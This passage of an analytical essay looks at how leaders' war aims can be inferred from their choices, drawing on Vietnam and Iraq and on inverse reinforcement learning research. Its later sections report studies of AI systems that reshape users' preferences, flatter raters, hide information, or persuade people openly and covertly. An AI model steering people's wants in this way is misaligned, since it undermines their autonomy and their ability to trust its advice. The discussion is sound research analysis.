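Many historians believe that Nixon and Kissinger sought a "decent interval", a gap between the American withdrawal and Saigon's collapse long enough to hide the connection. Jeffrey Kimball has made the fullest case for this view. His History News Network article *Nixon and Kissinger Obfuscations About Vietnam* reproduces Kissinger's marginal note in the briefing book for his secret trip to China in July 1971: "We want a decent interval. You have our assurance." Kimball thinks that Nixon and Kissinger paced the withdrawals and stalled in the negotiations so that Thieu would last beyond the 1972 election. Another History News Network article quotes Kissinger telling Nixon on 6 October 1972 that "our terms will eventually destroy"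 Thieu.

Pierre Asselin rejects this reading. Thieu was furious about the draft agreement that Kissinger reached in October 1972, because it left North Vietnamese troops in the South. If Nixon had wanted only an interval, Asselin argues, he could have ignored Thieu and signed with Hanoi. Instead he sent Kissinger back in November with 69 changes that Saigon wanted. *Nixon’s War* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the conflict, finds this argument persuasive. In December, after the talks stalled, Nixon sent heavy bombers over Hanoi, partly to show Thieu that America would punish any violation of the agreement. On this view the agreement depended on a real threat to return, which Congress removed. On 29 June 1973 Nixon, weakened by the Watergate scandal, signed a law that ended funds for combat anywhere in Indochina from mid-August.

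Larry Berman also believes that Nixon meant to keep using American air power to preserve South Vietnam. *Election Role In Vietnam Pullout?* (CBS News, 2004) reported that Ken Hughes, who had transcribed the recording, called it a "taped confession". Berman thought it showed that Kissinger advocated the decent interval and that Nixon had more doubts. Kissinger said that Nixon sometimes got discouraged, but that abandoning Saigon was never his policy, and pointed to letters in which Nixon told him not to let the election affect the negotiations.

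*Audience Costs and the Vietnam War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2014), the forum in which Trachtenberg discussed Kennedy, includes a debate on the same question. Bronwyn Lewis concluded that the evidence strongly favours the decent interval interpretation. Betts was only "half convinced", because he saw a difference between planning to withdraw without victory and planning to accept defeat. That distinction fits the recording, in which Nixon sounds ready to take a large risk that South Vietnam will fall, and to arrange for others to be blamed if it does. It is harder to say whether he hoped it would survive, and he may not have known himself.

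A decision on whether to bomb North Vietnam again would have shown whether Nixon meant to defend Saigon or wanted only an interval before it fell. The North violated the agreement almost at once, and defending Saigon would eventually have required more bombing. But Congress banned it from August 1973, and Nixon resigned a year later. The absence of bombing is therefore consistent with either aim.

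Comparing the two landslides is more informative than looking at either alone. Each motive implies something about how a president would act once voters can't punish him.

| What the president mainly wants | Johnson, 1965 | Nixon, after November 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| To stay in office | Leave early, if he believes Humphrey | Nothing left to protect, so leave |
| To contain communism and protect America's reputation | Escalate as far as necessary | Leave only with a real threat to return |
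| To avoid personal humiliation | Escalate, and put off defeat | Leave, if others will get the blame |
| To pass domestic laws | Avoid defeat, and also a public debate | No clear prediction |
| **What he did** | Escalated, and avoided a debate | Bombed the North in December, then signed in January |

Staying in office is the weakest explanation in this table. It explains Johnson's choices only if he held a mistaken belief, and it doesn't explain why Nixon, with no election ahead of him, spent December bombing Hanoi for terms he could largely have had in October. Containment and the fear of humiliation both remain plausible. So does a version of Ellsberg's Rule 1 that leaves out the election: do not lose South Vietnam while anyone can blame you for it. This rule is probably the most one can recover from these choices. It counts as an aim in the sense that it explains what two very different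 presidents did, but a planner who took it as the purpose of the war would design campaigns to postpone an outcome rather than achieve one.

### Iraq, 2003

In his foreword to the 2016 edition of Gelb and Betts's book, Fareed Zakaria sees the habit of choosing the middle option in America's later wars in the Middle East. That habit is a poor description of the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, because no ally was about to collapse and President George W. Bush went straight to the equivalent of step 9. The rules fit Iraq better once the war was going wrong. In January 2007, two months after his party lost Congress, Bush sent more than 20,000 extra troops to avoid a defeat. He could not stand for election again either, so his choice is further evidence that a president's dread of losing a war doesn't depend on the next election.

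Historians still disagree about why Bush invaded Iraq. The administration cited weapons of mass destruction, links to terrorists and the benefits of democracy. Melvyn Leffler, in *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023), puts most weight on officials' fear of another attack after September 2001, combined with confidence in American power. The political scientist Ahsan Butt argued in 2019 that the purpose was to demonstrate American strength after the attacks, and that Iraq was a convenient place to do it. Others point to officials who had wanted Saddam Hussein removed since the 1990s. All of these were reasons to invade, but they would have led to different decisions if United Nations inspectors, who returned to Iraq in November 2002, had had time to certify that it had no weapons of mass destruction. A president who feared the weapons could then have called off the invasion, while one who wanted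 to make an example of Saddam would still have had to invade. Bush invaded before the inspectors had finished. In 2004, when searches had found no stockpiles, he said he would have made the same decision, but he was running for re-election.

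## When can aims be inferred from choices at all?

Historians can keep arguing about why Bush invaded Iraq because several motives would have led him to the same decision. Economists studying shoppers' choices faced this problem long before computer scientists tried to infer goals automatically.

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to base the theory of consumers on their choices alone. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the one she bought. Samuelson required only that she be consistent, meaning that she never buys the other basket when she can afford the first. Other economists later proved that a shopper who passes a somewhat stricter version of this test behaves as if she were maximising a utility function. With enough consistent choices, an analyst could compute values much like the V in the model of President Sorel. But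 those values need not have existed before the choices, since the students whose bids followed their social security numbers were consistent too.

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued that choices alone do not show motive. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he contrasted two reasons a person might act to stop a stranger's torture. One person feels sick at the thought of it, which Sen called sympathy. Another feels no worse off but thinks torture is wrong, which he called commitment. Both act the same way, but if they were offered a pill that removed the distress, only the first would have a reason to take it.

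In a later article Sen showed how a sensible person can look confused to someone who doesn't know her motive. A dinner guest sees one apple left in the bowl and politely takes nothing, but if there are two, she takes one. By Samuelson's test she has contradicted herself, because she chose nothing over an apple and then an apple over nothing. Yet she followed the same rule of manners both times. A president may likewise refuse to be the first to leave an alliance but leave once another member has gone. An analyst has to know that motive to decide whether "leave" is the same option on both occasions.

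### How inverse reinforcement learning works

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000 as a way to compute an agent's goals from a series of its decisions. The method requires knowing the states the world can be in, the actions available, and the chance that each action leads from one state to another. It also requires a record of what the agent did in each state and a discount factor, which measures how much less the agent cares about later results. The output is a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number.

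The learner also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent turns goals into choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the three that researchers use most. One is that the agent always picks the best action. Another, Boltzmann rationality, is that better actions are more likely but mistakes happen:

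$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(b)}}$$

Q(*a*) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action *a*, and β measures how reliably the agent picks well. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the agent becomes almost certain to take the best action. For a single decision, Q is the expected value from the Sorel model. In the remaining model, maximum causal entropy, the agent gives up some reward to keep its behaviour varied. Skalse and Abate defend this as a rough picture of people who know they make mistakes and so prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections they might miss.

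Economists separately developed almost the same method, called dynamic discrete choice. Their version assumes that people make no mistakes but have reasons the observer can't see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this model and the causal entropy model predict exactly the same choices, so no record of behaviour could show which is right. If Sorel makes one odd decision in ten, she may have made a mistake or had a reason the observer can't see.

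Inferring aims from choices can work very well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study that learned drivers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Drivers make the same kind of choice again and again, and a map shows where each road leads. But a president makes a few large decisions about a war, with no comparable model of their consequences.

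### Two leaders with the same record

Two hypothetical leaders illustrate a problem other than lack of data. Each has an ally that is losing a war, and each can withdraw, hold or escalate. Leader A wants the ally to survive and assigns its survival a value of 10. Leader B's only aim is to avoid a visible defeat before the next election, and he assigns such a defeat a value of −10. Both also weigh the downsides of each option.

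| Option | Cost | Chance the ally survives | Chance of defeat before the election | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | −9 |
| Hold | 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2 | −8 |
| Escalate | 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3 | −7 |

Both leaders escalate, and both hold if a law rules out escalation. B's score is exactly 10 lower than A's on every line, because in this war the ally either survives or falls before the election. If *p* is the chance of survival and *c* the cost, A's score is 10*p* − *c* and B's is −10(1 − *p*) − *c*, which equals 10*p* − *c* − 10.

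A and B also make the same mistakes equally often. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives A a 9 percent chance of withdrawing, 24 percent of holding and 67 percent of escalating. B's scores are each 10 lower, which divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so his percentages are identical. No number of such decisions would distinguish the two men. According to Rawat and Rust, we can learn only the differences between the values of options from the frequency of choices, not their levels. Here, we can infer only that each man scores escalating 1 point above holding and holding 1 point above withdrawing.

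Economists often fill the gap by fixing the value of one option in advance. If an analyst assumes that withdrawing is worth 0, they will infer values of 0, 1 and 2 for both leaders. Rawat and Rust call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong one still fits past behaviour perfectly but can mispredict what people do when circumstances change.

Suppose a diplomat brings a settlement that delays the ally's collapse until after the election. It costs 1, and it leaves a 0.1 chance that the ally survives in the long run and a 0.1 chance of defeat before the election. A scores it at 10 × 0.1 − 1 = 0 and still escalates. B scores it at −10 × 0.1 − 1 = −2, far better than −7, and signs. With β = 1, B would sign 99 times in 100 and A about 3 times, so a single signature is strong evidence for B's aim. An observer can tell two aims apart only when the leader faces an option that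 he or she would treat differently under each aim.

Most real leaders would care about both things. Suppose Leader C gives weight *w* to the ally's survival and 1 − *w* to avoiding defeat before the election. C's scores for the first three options differ from A's by a constant, so every value of *w* produces the same record of choices. C's response to the settlement narrows the range, because C signs if *w* is below 0.625 and escalates if it is higher. If C refuses, the diplomat could offer a better settlement that gives the ally a 0.3 chance of surviving, which C accepts if *w* is below 0.833. If C refuses the first settlement and accepts the second, *w* is between 0.625 and 0.833. McNaughton's claim that reputation made up 70 percent of the American aim is about a weight like *w*, and testing it would have required offers that saved reputation and lost territory, or the reverse.

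An observer can use the settlement to tell A from B only if he knows what they believe. A also signs if he thinks the ally's chance of long-run survival is above 0.4. This is one reason Nixon's signature in 1973 has not resolved the argument about a decent interval. Impatience also makes the two hard to tell apart, because a leader who sincerely wants the ally to survive but gives no weight to anything after the election behaves exactly like B. Whether this is a different aim or a short horizon is partly a matter of words, but the difference would matter to an adviser, since a leader with a short horizon might be open to persuasion about the future.

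### What a learner gains by choosing the situations

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity about the goals behind observed choices. Representational ambiguity doesn't matter because it never affects decisions. For example, adding 10 to every reward, or doubling them all, changes no decision in any situation. Ambiguity is experimental, and does matter, when two goals fit the choices observed so far but would lead to different choices in some other situation.

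Their example is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square marked *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps another square, *y*, is somewhat rewarding too and lies on the way. If the experimenter moves the walls so that *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4, and the agent goes to *y*, then *y* has some value, and the observer can start to work out how much.

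Amin and Singh prove that a learner that can set up any situation can find the whole reward function to any precision, apart from its units and zero point. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes and of the precision required. The learner first finds the best and worst outcomes by offering choices between pairs. It then offers each remaining outcome as a certainty against a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent.

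Sorel values a friendly government at 100, a quiet border at 60 and a long war at 0. She chooses a quiet border over an even chance of the other two, so she values it above 50. She gambles when the chance of a friendly government is 75 percent, so she values the quiet border below 75. Seven such questions are enough to find the value to within a point.

The proof needs an agent who chooses perfectly, believes the odds the experimenter announces, and wants the same things throughout. The first condition is the most doubtful for people. The procedure asks them to choose between gambles, and for the students in the betting experiments it would give a precise figure that depended on how the question was asked. A president's staff also cannot offer real lotteries over wars, only hypothetical questions with nothing at stake in the answers.

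A more realistic learner can change only some features of a situation. In Amin and Singh's simulations, the learner could build walls on a 10-by-10 grid where one square was worth 10 and five were worth 1. From a single maze, even the best of the standard methods they tried was wrong by more than 5 about some square. Amin and Singh show that a learner who keeps picking the maze expected to rule out the most candidate goals needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible plan. A planning staff has similar limits. It can't rearrange the war, but it decides which courses of action to draw up, and it could include one because the president's answer would be informative.

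### What stays ambiguous when the model is right

Skalse and Abate asked how much a learner can infer about an agent's reward function from its choices in one situation, under each of the standard behavioural models. If the agent makes random errors of the Boltzmann kind, or follows the causal entropy model, all the reward functions that fit the record rank every possible plan in the same order, so the remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the situation doesn't change. If the agent always chooses perfectly, the record identifies the best plan but usually not the order of the others. A leader who never makes mistakes is therefore harder to learn from. Occasional mistakes show how close the second-best option came, which planners need to know when the best option is no longer available.

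The guarantee no longer holds when the situation changes. A reward function learned under one set of odds may be as wrong as possible under another, even if the odds differ only slightly. Sorel's decision in March shows how this happens. Her offensive, with a 70 percent chance of a friendly government and a 30 percent chance of a long war, scored 70 and the ceasefire 54. Another president might value a friendly government at −2,930, a quiet border at about −726 and a long war at 7,070. For her the offensive also scores 70 and the ceasefire 54, so she decides the same way and makes errors at the same rate. If the chance of a friendly government rises to 71 percent, Sorel scores the offensive at 71, but the other president scores it at −30 and takes the ceasefire.

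The choices perfectly fit a president who longs for endless war, and we rule out that aim using what we know about people. Observing more varied situations also helps narrow down the possible aims. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two settings with sufficiently different odds are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, provided the observer knows the odds and the discount factor.

### What happens when the model is wrong

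Every behavioural model of a person is partly wrong, so Skalse and Abate also worked out which errors each model tolerates. A learner that assumes perfect choice tolerates none. One that assumes Boltzmann errors can misjudge β, the agent's reliability, and still rank every plan correctly. It can also find the best plan for any agent who tries every option sometimes and picks the best one most often.

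No standard model can reliably infer a leader's aims from his choices if it has the odds or the discount factor even slightly wrong. The relevant odds are the ones the leader believed. An engineer who used the CIA's estimates, when Johnson was acting on his own gloomier ones, would wrongly attribute the effect of his pessimism to his goals.

These worst-case results show that a small error can do great harm, but not that it usually does. Skalse and Abate acknowledge a similar limit to another of their proofs, which shows that small errors in the observed behaviour can cause problems, but demonstrates this only for agents who are nearly indifferent to everything. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred goals, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Better psychology therefore ought to help, though it will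 not produce an exactly correct model of what a particular president expected.

### Goals and methods can't be separated by watching

Some researchers hoped to learn the behavioural model and the goal together, from the same record. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this can't work without further assumptions. They describe a person by a pair, a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, where the planner is whatever turns goals into behaviour, including all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour:

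$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any behaviour π and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into π, because a planner can produce π no matter what goal it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help. Amin and Singh's experimenter avoids this problem only by assuming that the agent chooses perfectly.

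An engineer's natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the pair, and find that absurd explanations are among the simplest. Applied to Johnson's decisions in Vietnam, their examples look like this:

| What he wanted | How he chose | Fit with his decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | Did what he did regardless | Perfect |
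| To make exactly the decisions he made | Always took what he wanted most at that moment | Perfect |
| To avoid making exactly those decisions | Always took what he wanted least at that moment | Perfect |

Each pair takes barely longer to describe than the decisions themselves. A realistic account also has to include the biases and their sizes. To explain the students' bids for keyboards, for example, it would have to state how much an arbitrary number shifts each person's price for each product. Reversing any account, so that the leader wants the opposite and chooses actions that work against that aim, adds almost nothing to its length. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a president who wanted to save South Vietnam from one who wanted to lose it but acted against that aim.

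Two steps in the argument are less certain than the proof that any goal fits the observed choices. First, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and the theorem holds only for languages that Armstrong and Mindermann consider reasonable. Second, their claim that realistic explanations are more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture. It seems safe, because psychologists have long tried and failed to find a short formula for human irrationality.

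They also give a case in which both explanations are sensible. Alice holds a strong poker hand, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by losing, because his confidence suggests to her that he has those cards. If Alice were a program, one could read the code to see which calculation it ran. Leaders' memoranda and recorded conversations are the closest equivalent to that code. Johnson's call to McGeorge Bundy is valuable because it records him weighing the question. Someone still has to interpret the words, and Armstrong and Mindermann warn that even a program's variable names may be misleading.

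### Finding the constraints instead

An analyst who already knows the goal can use the same methods to infer constraints. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) take an agent with a known reward function and look for the prohibitions that best explain its behaviour. They tested the method on simulated agents and on recordings of people walking round an obstacle.

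*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a procedure that starts with no constraints, adds whichever one makes the observed behaviour most likely, and repeats. Suppose Leader A, whose aim everyone knows, holds on five separate occasions. If he were free to escalate, the chance of his holding would be 24 percent each time and about 1 in 1,100 for all five. If a law forbade escalation, it would be 73 percent each time and about 1 in 5 for all five. His record is therefore more than 200 times as likely under a hidden ban. But banning every option a leader has never taken would explain any record, so the algorithm weighs a better fit against the number of constraints it adds, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

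The inference fails if the goal is uncertain. A leader who values the ally's survival at 7 instead of 10 scores withdrawing at 0.7, holding at 0.8 and escalating at 0.6. If he makes few mistakes, he also holds every time, even though no law is stopping him. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says researchers generally assume the reward is known because many combinations of rewards and constraints explain the same behaviour. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) accepts the same limit, and says its method would probably treat a person's mistakes as evidence of constraints that don't exist.

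Either reading can explain Johnson's refusal to send troops into Laos. A learner that assumed his goal was victory would infer that something else kept him out of Laos, perhaps fear of China, while one that used Ellsberg's rules could explain the refusal without that assumption.

Ignoring constraints can also lead to wrong inferences. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can fold a constraint into the reward, as if the agent disliked whatever the constraint prevented. The inferred reward may predict well while the constraint lasts and fail once it is lifted. A system that had watched Leader A under the ban might conclude that he valued the ally at 7, and keep drafting plans to hold after the legislature repealed the law. The paper also gives a mathematical condition for recovering the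 reward exactly. Roughly, the analyst must know enough about the reward's form to rule out any candidate that could imitate the constraint. With leaders, this would mean knowing, for instance, that the aim concerned only the ally's fate and could not include a distaste for escalation in itself.

Another approach is to compare people who want different things but face the same limits. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a method that infers one shared constraint from several tasks with known rewards. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) removes the need to know the rewards. Its example is driving, where people take different routes in different styles but all stay in lane and keep their distance, and this shared behavior suggests the rules of the road.

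American presidents are a possible counterpart. Their aims have varied, but none has used nuclear weapons in war since August 1945, so one could infer a shared constraint with some confidence. That record wouldn't show whether they feared retaliation, obeyed a norm or found the weapons abhorrent, and an abhorrence they all shared would be part of what they wanted, not a constraint on it. The method also recovers only the limits, so each president's own aim remains as unclear as before.

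### How far modest assumptions go

Inferring goals may still be possible, because people often agree about one another's aims and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set would be enough. For a leader at war, one might assume that he doesn't want his own country ruined, that he seldom picks the option he believes is worst, and that his aims don't reverse from one week to the next without a reason.

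*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) offers a practical way to learn from people who perform imperfectly. The method compares their behaviour with some behaviour known to be much worse, and chooses the reward function under which theirs scores higher by the widest margin. An analyst could use a nuclear attack on Hanoi as a course far worse than anything Johnson did. That would rule out the hypotheses that he wanted nothing and that he wanted to lose.

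These assumptions are less reliable across cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so an analyst's common sense may mislead when the leader is foreign. For the analyst's own president, the assumptions are reasonable and rule out nearly all the absurd explanations. But they can't distinguish Leader A from Leader B, because both are ordinary politicians. The general proof therefore matters less here than the shortage of options that would reveal a leader's aims.

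Evidence about a leader's beliefs can also help an analyst infer aims. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that worked in the opposite direction from inverse reinforcement learning. Since servers want to win the game, researchers could use where they served to infer how likely they thought each serve was to succeed. In war, an analyst can't infer both aims and beliefs from choices alone, but could use knowledge of one to look for the other. Intelligence estimates and records of meetings, on which Ellsberg relied, are independent evidence of what a leader expected.

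### When prediction can do without the true aim

For some purposes the ambiguity doesn't matter. A planner choosing among withdrawing, holding and escalating can serve A and B equally well without being told which of them it is working for. The ambiguity is also harmless under some changes in circumstances. If new equipment cuts the cost of holding from 2 to 0.5, both leaders switch to holding, because the cost enters both scores in the same way. Rawat and Rust point to research showing that important classes of predictions about changed circumstances remain valid even when the data can't determine the reward.

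Wars add an opponent who reacts to the leader's moves. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward under which a player would respond to the other side in about the same way as under their true reward, rather than trying to recover the true reward exactly. Even this can be impossible if the learner has seen only one pair of strategies. Someone studying a war is usually in this position, because they see only what each side did against what the other side actually did.

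The true aim matters as soon as the results that the rival aims concern are no longer linked. A new settlement can break the link, and so can the passing of an election. Once the election is over, B has no defeat left to fear. He scores withdrawing at 0, holding at −2 and escalating at −5, so he brings the troops home, while A still escalates. A system that had predicted both men perfectly for four years would be wrong about one of them within a day, and nobody could have foreseen the error from its record.

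The difference between A and B matters more when software proposes plans as well as predicting choices. If a planner searches widely and scores every plan by its estimate of the leader's aim, it will eventually find a plan like the settlement, which requires little and does very well on one reading but badly on the other. If the planner mistook A for B, it would recommend that he sign away his ally, and if it mistook B for A, it would recommend sending an army to a war that he would gladly have left. Finding such a plan also gives the planner its best chance to learn which leader it is working for, provided that it shows him the settlement and the escalation side by side and states the odds for the ally and for the election separately.

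## Could an AI create the aims it is trying to learn?

When an AI planner shows a leader a settlement and an escalation, it learns from the leader's choice, but the leader may be weighing the two for the first time. Davidson found that presidents often name their objectives only after seeing some options. If software drafts the options, it may help form the aim that it then records.

Learning a leader's aims from their choices can become a loop. The system drafts a menu of plans, and the leader decides what matters most while comparing them. The system records the choice as evidence of an aim the leader held all along. It then drafts the next menu to serve that aim and leaves out plans that serve other aims, so the leader's next choice will probably confirm the record.

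### One president, two first menus

Suppose President Sorel has settled nothing in March, except that she cares who governs across the border and how quiet the border is. Let *w* be the weight she gives to the government and 1 − *w* the weight she gives to quiet. A plan that scores *G* for government and *Q* for quiet is then worth

$$wG + (1-w)Q$$

An offensive scores 0.8 for government and 0.2 for quiet, and a ceasefire scores 0.1 for government and 0.8 for quiet. If somebody pressed her in March, she would weigh the two aims equally. That puts the offensive at 0.50 and the ceasefire at 0.45, nearly a tie.

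She now uses one of two planning systems. Anvil, which learned mostly from campaign plans, first offers her a choice of a raid, an attack on the rebels' main town, or a full invasion. Harbour, which learned mostly from diplomatic records, first offers a local truce, a truce with foreign monitors, or a truce with a joint council to run the province. With either system she takes the middle option, as many of the camera buyers did. Suppose each approval moves *w* by 0.1 towards the aim of the approved plan, and she approves two more plans of the same kind by the summer.

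| | Weight on government | Offensive | Ceasefire |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, with either system | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| After three approvals with Anvil | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| After three approvals with Harbour | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.66 |

If both systems now offer her the offensive and the ceasefire together, she chooses the offensive with Anvil and the ceasefire with Harbour, and each system would have predicted her choice. Neither told her anything false or argued for anything. An inspector who read either log would find a president with a clear aim and a planner that served it, and would have no reason to ask about the first menu. One approval would have been enough to make the two Sorels choose differently, since with *w* at 0.4 the ceasefire already scores 0.52 and the offensive 0.44.

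The example assumes that approving a plan changes what Sorel values, which has some experimental support. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review experiments in which people valued an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less, mostly when their preferences had been weak or uncertain. But such shifts can fade, as they did for the people choosing between jobs. If Sorel's faded between meetings, *w* would drift back to 0.5, and she might consider either plan. Anvil's log would stay the same, though, and its menus would still contain only attacks. So even a president whose aims never changed could end up fighting the war that the first menu started, unless she demanded other options, as Obama did.

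### Whose wants should the system serve?

It is hard to say what serving a person means if the service changes what that person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem in mathematical form. The usual model has a system acting in a changing world while one fixed reward function scores every step. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's state of mind, which covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The system's actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function. The score for a whole course of events is still a sum,

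$$U = \sum_t R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where *s*ₜ is the state of the world at step *t* and *a*ₜ is what the system does. But somebody has to decide which θ does the scoring.

In their simplest example, an AI system can either expose Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially scores exposure at −100, but the first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further one at 100. A system that adds up his scores as they arrive breaks even after two exposures and is ahead after three, so it converts him, and the converted Bob approves.

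Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person who has two possible states of mind and cannot return from the new one to the old. If the person would, on average, score the system higher after the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about. Suppose Sorel would now give a system's plans 6 points a month, but would give them 8 if she wanted only quiet, because truces are easier to draft well. If the system loses 10 points of approval by shifting her, it makes up the loss in five months. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar incentive for an assistant to persuade its user to give instructions that are easier to satisfy.

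Making the system short-sighted removes some of these incentives but creates others. A short-sighted system will favour clickbait, because it attracts attention now and reduces trust only later. In war planning, such a system might favour what Ellsberg called desperate proposals, because presidents tended to accept them when they were made.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what such a system should aim for.

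| Definition | Whose wants score the plans | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | It pays to move the person towards wants that are easy to satisfy |
| Final | The person's at the end | Any influence is allowed if the person ends up content |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Early wants can become locked in, even if the person later changes for good reasons |
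| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | It can't help anyone to better wants, and some unwanted influence remains |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, provided the wants develop as they would have without the system | Often only inaction is allowed |
| Myopic | The person's right now, ignoring the future | The system is less capable, and tricks like clickbait still pay |
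| Privileged | One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still change the person |
| Unanimous | Every set the person could come to have must prefer the plan to inaction | Often only inaction is allowed |

The usual way of training language models on human ratings comes close to the "final" definition. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so a model can earn higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information. A system that serves people's initial wants can't gain by changing them, but it may hold people to wants they would come to regret. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that served his first wish would push him into poetry and keep him there. Sorel might likewise want in March to install a new government and,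 after a year of occupying the country, want only to leave.

The unanimous rule is the most careful of the eight. Suppose that leaving things as they are scores 0.35 for both government and quiet. The offensive fails because the Sorel whom Harbour produces scores it at 0.32, and the ceasefire fails because the Sorel whom Anvil produces scores it at 0.24. Unless someone drafts a plan that suits both, the system must do nothing under this rule. Doing nothing isn't neutral in a war, since the rockets keep falling. It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean, because if the software drafts no plans, Sorel's generals will bring their own. Carroll and colleagues assume that an inactive policy exists and concede that defining one is difficult in practice.

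Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that people welcome. A truthful report on civilian deaths changes θ if it turns Sorel against the offensive, and so does a menu that omits a ceasefire. Most people would approve of the report and object to the menu, but the equations don't distinguish them. They are still cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to weigh past selves against future ones.

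Kanwal and Tran think that systems can't avoid influencing people, so designers should limit that influence. One of their limits caps how much conflict a system may cause between a person's passing wants and lasting values. Another requires that the person, looking back at the end, would not prefer another course that was readily available. That test has the same weakness as the "final" definition, since both Sorels would endorse the path that shaped them. A cap on the size of the shift would help more, but even a small shift can change the choice of someone near a tie. If Harbour could move *w* by only 0.05, the ceasefire would still score higher, by 0.485 to 0.47. Kanwal and Tran offer their framework as a sketch and don't test it.

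Others have studied the loop across whole populations. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) examines how well AI systems keep up as a society's values change. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back, and then train on the result. It proposes that this loop entrenches existing beliefs, including false ones. A government would have a similar loop if officials drafted their memoranda with Anvil and Anvil later trained on them.

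### How strongly can an AI move people?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of them, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with an AI model or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

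The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. These results are a reason for caution about having an AI brief a president at its full speed.

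AI also increased donations to Save the Children. When the researchers let people give away part of a £1 bonus, an AI raised about 21 pence more per person than a neutral chat did, compared with 7 pence more for professional fundraisers. However, the AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. This is less reassuring in a war, because a president persuaded to approve an offensive will have sent the troops long before her opinion fades.

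Covert AI persuasion had much less effect than open persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The study assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

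The three researchers find this reassuring for democracies, because a chatbot can't force voters to sit through an open argument. But a leader who asks for a briefing has chosen to hear one. The covert chatbot also had to wait for its subject to come up, whereas every conversation with a war-planning system is about the war.

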